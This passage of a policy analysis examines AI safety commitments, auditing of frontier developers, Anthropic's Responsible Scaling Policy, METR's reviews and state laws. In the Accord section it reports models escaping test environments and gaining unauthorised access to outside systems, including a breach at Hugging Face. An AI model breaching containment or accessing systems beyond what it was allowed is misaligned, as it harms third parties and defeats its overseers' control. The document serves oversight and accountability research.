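Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would be enough to show the company had met it. The details can go in an appendix if the main text has to stay readable.

A targeted commitment is tailored to the company that signs it. All 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge accepted nearly identical commitments, including some that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. By contrast, in a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

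To allow public verification, the researchers suggested that each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did for each commitment. The report should help readers work out whether the company did anything it would not have done anyway. Several companies had already described their own compliance, but the researchers did not always accept these descriptions. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers preferred the format of an Anthropic web page that lists each commitment beside the actions the company took, though they did not endorse the contents.

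A report of this kind would make a checker's work much easier, but it would still be the company's own account. The 2026 Accord includes a checker, which the 2023 pledge lacked.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both scored well above average on that pledge, are not among the six. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to a future machine that outperforms people at everything.

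The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company will have four "layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
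- **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

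Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environment meant to contain them.

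The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text creates no regulatory requirement but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### The dates added in December

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force, the White House published five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

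| Deadline | What each company will do | What would show that it had done so? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An organisation chart, though an existing team might qualify |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract or a public announcement |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
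| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if outsiders can see them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who would check whether the company is complying | Minutes would prove a meeting, but not holding one would prove no breach |

The September signatories included xAI, but the December list names SpaceX instead. An auditor would want to know which of Musk's companies, and which of their models, the promise covers.

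The roadmap is the easiest item to check because the companies have promised to announce it. Any reporter can look for six roadmaps on 1 January. A reporter could also ask each company to name its auditor, but a company that declined might still have met the deadline.

Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Under the accountants' assurance standard, a practitioner must establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting a job. A developer could solve this by agreeing on criteria with the auditor in the contract, or by first asking for a review of the draft standards. But an auditor hired on 31 December to assess controls against standards due on 31 January is unlikely to have much to report to a board committee that meets the same day.

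Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on time, meet every December and January date, and still have no completed audit a year later.

### The six questions applied to both pledges

The six questions from the start make it easier to see where the Accord improves on the 2023 pledge.

| Question | 2023 pledge | 2026 Accord, with the December dates |
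| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cover? | Generative models beyond the industry's frontier or, from September 2023, beyond the company's own best | "Frontier" models, with no reported cut-off |
| What condition must hold? | Mostly general aims | Controls must be "operating as intended" |
| How often does someone test it? | Red-teaming for major new releases, with no schedule for most other promises | Monitoring during training and deployment, but no interval between audits |
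| What record must exist? | Public reports on new models | Reports to the board committee, plus a public roadmap |
| Who checks, and with what access? | No one checks compliance | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and directors, with no stated access for the auditor |
| What follows from failure? | No penalty | The company must fix the problem, with no penalty if it doesn't |

The biggest improvement is the change in who does the checking. The requirement to fix problems is also new, and it gives the board committee something specific to ask about.

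A developer could meet this condition and still miss most of what its AI agents do. Suppose it designs its monitoring software to review one in every hundred sessions in which the agents act on their own. If the software does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Someone other than the auditor has to judge whether one in a hundred is enough, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

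Still, the test would catch some serious failures. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, recalls OpenAI's disclosure that a model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. That model was behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The mechanism did not operate as intended, so a competent auditor who tested it beforehand might have found the weakness.

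How much such an auditor could find depends on its access. A three-week inspection of a few documents and one model would satisfy the outside check as worded, and so would a year inside the company with access to logs and staff. The signatories did not name an assurance level, so "audited under the Accord" could describe either. Some companies already work with outsiders, as Anthropic does with METR, and could presumably count that work towards the promise.

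The Accord is precise about dates but not about content. It is better targeted than the 2023 pledge because its text addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models and leaves out the many firms that only build products on them. Nvidia is an awkward fit because its main business is selling chips, yet it has the same duties as OpenAI. The Accord is weakest on public verification, since the auditor's findings go to the board committee and no term requires either to publish anything. The 2023 pledge was vague, but it did oblige companies to report to the public on their new models.

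### The case for voluntary pledges

The signatories first appeal to trust in their defence. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). This is a reasonable goal, but the public needs a reason for that confidence, and the auditor's findings would be the obvious one.

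There are better arguments for voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, which matters when nobody yet knows the best way to monitor thousands of AI agents. A company that isn't worried about being sued can design a test to find problems, whereas one facing a penalty may design it mainly to limit its legal risk. Companies can also adopt one practice across countries whose laws differ. And if Congress later writes the Accord's measures into law, it will be able to see which of them worked.

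A pledge can be useful to outsiders even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Without Google's public promises, the missing Gemini card would have been disappointing, but outsiders would have had no reason to ask whether Google had broken a promise.

Critics mainly complain that a company can get credit for signing and then do little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues say a company may implement only part of a voluntary scheme, or implement it so opaquely that no one can tell. They add that even a well-meaning company may struggle if a measure depends on suppliers or competitors who have no reason to join in.

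The evidence on whether pledges change behaviour is thin. A journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking but showed less progress on information sharing and public reporting. Neither that article nor the scorecard can show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The Accord's effect will also be hard to isolate because, as Deutscher notes, its signatories had already put several of its practices in place.

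Flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe how an auditor should test a model. But a company could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a completion date without restricting its engineers, so flexibility is a much weaker reason for leaving those out.

### Who may audit, and who pays

The Accord does not define a qualified auditor or independence, and it has no rules on conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai's examples include a firm that examines controls it helped to design, and a firm that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

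Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. Fortune states this at the top of the article. The commercial interest is a reason to be careful about Desai's preferred solution, especially the role of accreditation, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the wording of the outside check, which does not define "independent".

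Most of the proposed remedies come from accountancy, which has had the same problem for much longer. The simplest is for auditors to disclose their financial ties to the developer. Desai wants them to disclose relevant commercial relationships before the work starts and document how they manage conflicts. Besides collecting the audit fee, an auditor might sell the developer consulting, own its shares or depend on it for early access to models. Disclosure takes little effort and could begin with the contracts due on 31 December. But readers would only learn that a conflict exists, and the auditor would still have the same reasons to be lenient with the client.

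A cooling-off period is meant to limit conflicts of interest when people move between developers and the organizations that evaluate them. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to criticize it, and a former employee of the developer may end up checking their own work. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI with a long waiting period would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors, because few people can both test a frontier model and understand a developer's internal systems, and many of them have worked for the developers.

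The conflict of interest over payment is harder to fix. If a developer's managers choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to renew its contract, the auditor could lose the client by writing a harsh report. One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund, from which a separate body appoints and pays the auditors. The upper AI Assurance Levels already depend on funding from someone other than the audited company. A smaller step would be to have the developer's independent directors appoint the auditor and set its fee. In US listed companies, a committee of independent directors does this for the financial auditor, so the company still pays but its managers do not control the fee.

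The Accord's board committee could do the same, although its stated role is only to oversee the work and receive reports. The arrangement would offer less protection at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board.

The most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects a sample of their audits and can fine or bar them. An AI version could review an auditor's files to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This would discourage auditors from competing for clients by being lenient, which disclosure alone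 would not do.

An overseer needs standards to inspect against, and the Accord leaves the companies under audit to set those standards at their meetings. The overseer also needs the power to see confidential files. The accounting board has that power by statute, and a voluntary accord cannot create it. The six companies could agree to hire only auditors who accept such inspections, but they would have to decide who runs the inspecting body and who pays for it, and a body they controlled would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

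## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its outside reviewers

Anthropic, one of the six companies that signed the Accord, already publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has reviewed parts of the first two reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework that the company adopted in September 2023 and has revised eight times, sets the rules for these reports. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems.

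Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It was still the latest version in early November, when *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared it with METR's findings. The policy sets a clear deadline for each report, but one of its main thresholds is hard to apply, and in 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

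### From compute triggers to a calendar

The policy has set an evaluation interval since its first version. Until 2026, part of that interval depended on effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains from better algorithms. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute.

| Version | When Anthropic had to assess its models again |
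| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In a published Risk Report every three to six months |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At the same interval, with each report covering models as of a date up to 30 days before publication |

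The compute trigger would prompt an evaluation of a much larger new model, and the time limit would prompt one for an older model that had improved through fine-tuning or better tools.

The Risk Report replaced both with a date that anyone can check. Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That was ten days before the six-month limit, counting from 24 February, when version 3.0 took effect. The report covered models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

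A fixed schedule works less well if progress speeds up. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month limit would have required an assessment first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and the old compute trigger would have required an assessment before the six-month limit. Under the current rule, Anthropic could go six months between reports while effective compute grew ninefold.

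Version 3.4 partly makes up for this by requiring extra reports on individual models. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides when these duties apply.

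Regular reports don't guarantee that a company finds its problems quickly, either. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. It was in the classifiers, the filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons.

### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings:

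- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required it to amend the policy as well.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

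Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was probably the least important for safety, but it is the easiest to describe and the hardest to dispute. If the company had promised to test its models "regularly", it would have had no lapse to report. The weak testing techniques could have mattered much more, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's abilities can miss a dangerous one, but experts could disagree about how much effort to bring them out is enough.

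Even the numbered interval was defined ambiguously, though Anthropic said it had clarified the definition. It also doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That reason is sensible, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one, but the company was also responding to a missed deadline.

Outsiders learned of the delay only from Anthropic, because they had no list of when internal tests were due or when staff finished them. By contrast, anyone would be able to see that a Risk Report was late.

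### What version 3 made firm

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 (2026) separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Status | Examples from version 3.4 | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company commitments | Risk Reports every three to six months; notice of every redaction; a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | The dates, the notices and whether the review took place |
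| Public goals, set out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Projects on security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Whether Anthropic published a grade for its own progress |
| Recommendations for the industry | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the most capable models | Very little, since Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone |

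Anthropic says the roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them. One was to launch several ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects. A reader can confirm that the company graded itself, but would need inside access to judge the quality of the projects.

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective-action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result they all want. The overall danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If a careful developer stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough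 to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. A promise to stop regardless of competitors means little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and the public may be better off knowing that in advance. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, points out that the labs could choose to stop. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's answer is that governments or other third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

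Until then, some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. An outside auditor would have even less, because the evidence is inside other companies. An auditor could have tested the old promise by examining Anthropic alone, although that promise was hard to keep.

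### The doubled rate of progress

Version 3.4 of the policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up its own development so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

Anthropic will consider this threshold met if either of two things happens:

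1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", probably because of the automation of AI research.

For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

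To judge whether progress has doubled, Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, and with the fastest rate it observed under that condition over at least three generations of models. Progress must be double the higher of the two. Under version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.4 specifies neither a period nor an index for measuring capabilities, so two auditors could start from different baselines.

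Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice. In version 3.1, it said the threshold meant double the progress in capabilities, not double researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An earlier threshold had caused similar trouble. Until February 2026, the policy had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, dropped the separate threshold. A company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will look as if it is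 avoiding the consequences, even if the old threshold was a poor one.

### How 1.97 differs from 2

The policy gives an example of the doubling. If a developer uses three times as much computing power in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate of progress, the developer makes two years' progress in one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

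More generally, if progress is *r* times as fast as the baseline, effective compute grows by a factor of 9<sup>*r*</sup> in a year. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the August Risk Report. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9<sup>1.97</sup>, or about 76, in a year, and a developer would make two years' baseline progress in a year and five and a half days.

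Nobody can measure AI progress that finely. The table applies the same formula to METR's later estimates of progress since October 2025. These estimates come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index doesn't measure effective compute, so the last column only shows what each speed-up would mean in the policy's example.

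| Estimate | Speed-up | Yearly growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Lower end of METR's 95% confidence interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Indicator in the August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |

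The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so whether Anthropic is over the threshold can depend on the choice of method.

METR's estimate also depends on the period it compared recent progress with, March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the recent speed-up would look larger than it was.

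Progress had also sped up earlier. Epoch AI found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. An auditor who treated the reasoning-model period as the fastest rate of progress achieved without much help from AI would set a much higher bar than one who used the years before it.

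### What counts as AI's contribution

Even a clear doubling would not be decisive, because the cause also matters under the policy. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure it called a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher told METR that the biggest factor was probably hiring, which does not count as automation under the policy.

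Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Anthropic could still have reached the threshold, because the policy requires a doubling in total, of which it need only be plausible that a substantial part came from automation. That is a fairly low bar, but competent auditors could easily disagree about what counts as "plausible" and "substantially".

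Anthropic's distinction between capabilities and productivity also makes a large difference. In the policy's example, computing power still grows threefold in a year, so for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms. If that computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find.

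In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would raise yearly growth in effective compute only from 9-fold to about 14-fold. If Anthropic had meant the threshold to refer to productivity, it would have crossed it much sooner. Its staff estimated in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

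### METR's review of the first Risk Report

METR's first review under version 3, published in May, concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. One piece of evidence was a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, question framing and narrow choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

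METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published an updated review beside the original and advised readers to use the original, which allowed them to see what the company had first claimed.

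Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists it as internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed different sections of the August report in October and November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk of sabotage by AI systems, whose rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a much larger investigation, whose main results METR published the same day.

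| | October review | November review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The internal version of the Risk Report | A private version of the report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and metrics, and about fifteen interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight", in METR's words | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, for the whole investigation |
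| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| How Anthropic used them | No veto and no redactions | It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the investigation |

The October reviewers made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions. They could check whether the company's argument made sense on paper, but not whether the facts in the report were true. They had less access than an auditor has at AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, where the auditor also queries a model and interviews staff.

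In November, METR could compare Anthropic's claims with the company's records. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", which Anthropic had denied.

The two versions of the August report help explain the disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it did not show how close to two the company thought the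 speedup was.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, roughly, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other team members reached different conclusions.

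Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although it gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on the company's own test scores, whereas an auditor at AAL-2 would repeat a sample of the tests.

The November review appeared twelve weeks after the Risk Report, almost halfway to the deadline for the next report. Under the policy, reviewers conducting a full external review should publish within 30 days of receiving a report. A review that involves eleven weeks inside the company would not fit that timetable, so Anthropic may have to choose between a prompt review and a thorough one.

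### What readers could not see

Anthropic said its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

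The redactions affected questions an outsider would most want to check. Cotra writes that they removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that they also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks but left in METR's finding that it saw none. So a reader can examine the benchmark trend but not the evidence about what caused it or how long it might last.

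Outsiders who use only released models have weaker evidence of the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that in the system card (Anthropic's name for a model card) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The estimate in a later system card was about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that without the internal models, one could still explain the recent gains as a single jump.

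Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. The explanation has some merit, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the very risk that the threshold is meant to detect, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

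The policy has some protections against excessive redaction. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and try to justify it briefly. It must also give the complete report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. Before version 3.4, Anthropic promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance.

The strongest protection is a full external review, in which the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons and comments on whether the redactions are reasonable. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The judgement about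 the redactions falls to Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

Anthropic concluded in August that it was below a factor of two, which also meant that an external review was not compulsory. It allowed METR's reviews anyway, and METR used them to criticise that conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot of information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

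### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's November review. Earlier that week, Anthropic had warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, judging by METR's report and the text of the policy.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

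The words "observe or expect" allow this, and they are useful because safeguards may come too late if a company waits until it has measured a doubling over several model generations. But the policy does not specify how soon the doubling must be expected, or how likely it must be. An auditor can check an observation against past test scores, but to check an expectation they would need the company's forecasts and some way of judging whether those were reasonable when made. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, but the public cannot see them.

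It is also unclear which promises the announcement triggers. The external review rule applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic attributed the crossing partly to models that do not exist yet. Read strictly, this could mean that no current model is "highly capable" and that a review of the next Risk Report is still optional. A more natural reading is that the company has met the threshold and should have the next heavily redacted report reviewed in full. Anthropic could settle this by stating before February which reading it accepts.

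The promise to delay development if Anthropic is clearly ahead is less ambiguous on this point, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". The promise still depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

### METR's independence

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group. SE Gyges had argued in September 2026 that METR is not independent. METR's independence matters a good deal because the redactions leave readers with little to rely on besides METR's word.

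METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free tokens for Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis. The tokens are a much weaker financial tie than an ordinary audit fee. The policy bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone there.

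The policy also rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR is harder to judge by this standard, because it can test public models without permission but could not have done the November investigation unless Anthropic had let it in. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it. A legal right to inspect the records would solve this problem, but paying auditors from a common fund would not, because the company would still control access.

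METR's published work gives some evidence against the charge. METR found the February report's evidence inadequate, and in November it contradicted Anthropic's public position on the threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would probably have done neither. METR also agreed both times that the risk from automated research was low. That agreement could reflect deference, but the judgment could just as easily be correct.

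The veto in the October agreement is a more serious concern than the free tokens. Anthropic didn't use the veto and METR disclosed it, but if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it was willing to accept. The November terms were better in this respect because METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

Anthropic has also described wider access for reviewers in an announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they did not have that level of access because they had agreed to their review before the announcement. They add that METR expects different terms in future. Wider access would let METR check more of Anthropic's claims, but readers would still have to trust METR about anything Anthropic redacted. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's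 judgement without publishing secrets, but the policy requires only one reviewer for each section of a report.

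## California and New York: laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks

Anthropic wrote its own safety policy and can rewrite it, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

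California and New York require developers to follow their own published frameworks rather than a safety standard set by the state. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

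The state penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, but developers decide most of what those frameworks promise. If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for two weeks before release, giving them only three days breaks the law. A competitor that never promised a testing period can legally give its testers three days or use no outside testers.

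### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act's fines and its requirement to publish a framework apply only to large developers.

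Outsiders can't always tell whom the act covers, because developers often keep their training compute secret. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year and must consider, among other things, whether anyone but the developer can verify who meets them.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
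- defining capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights
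- identifying and responding to safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
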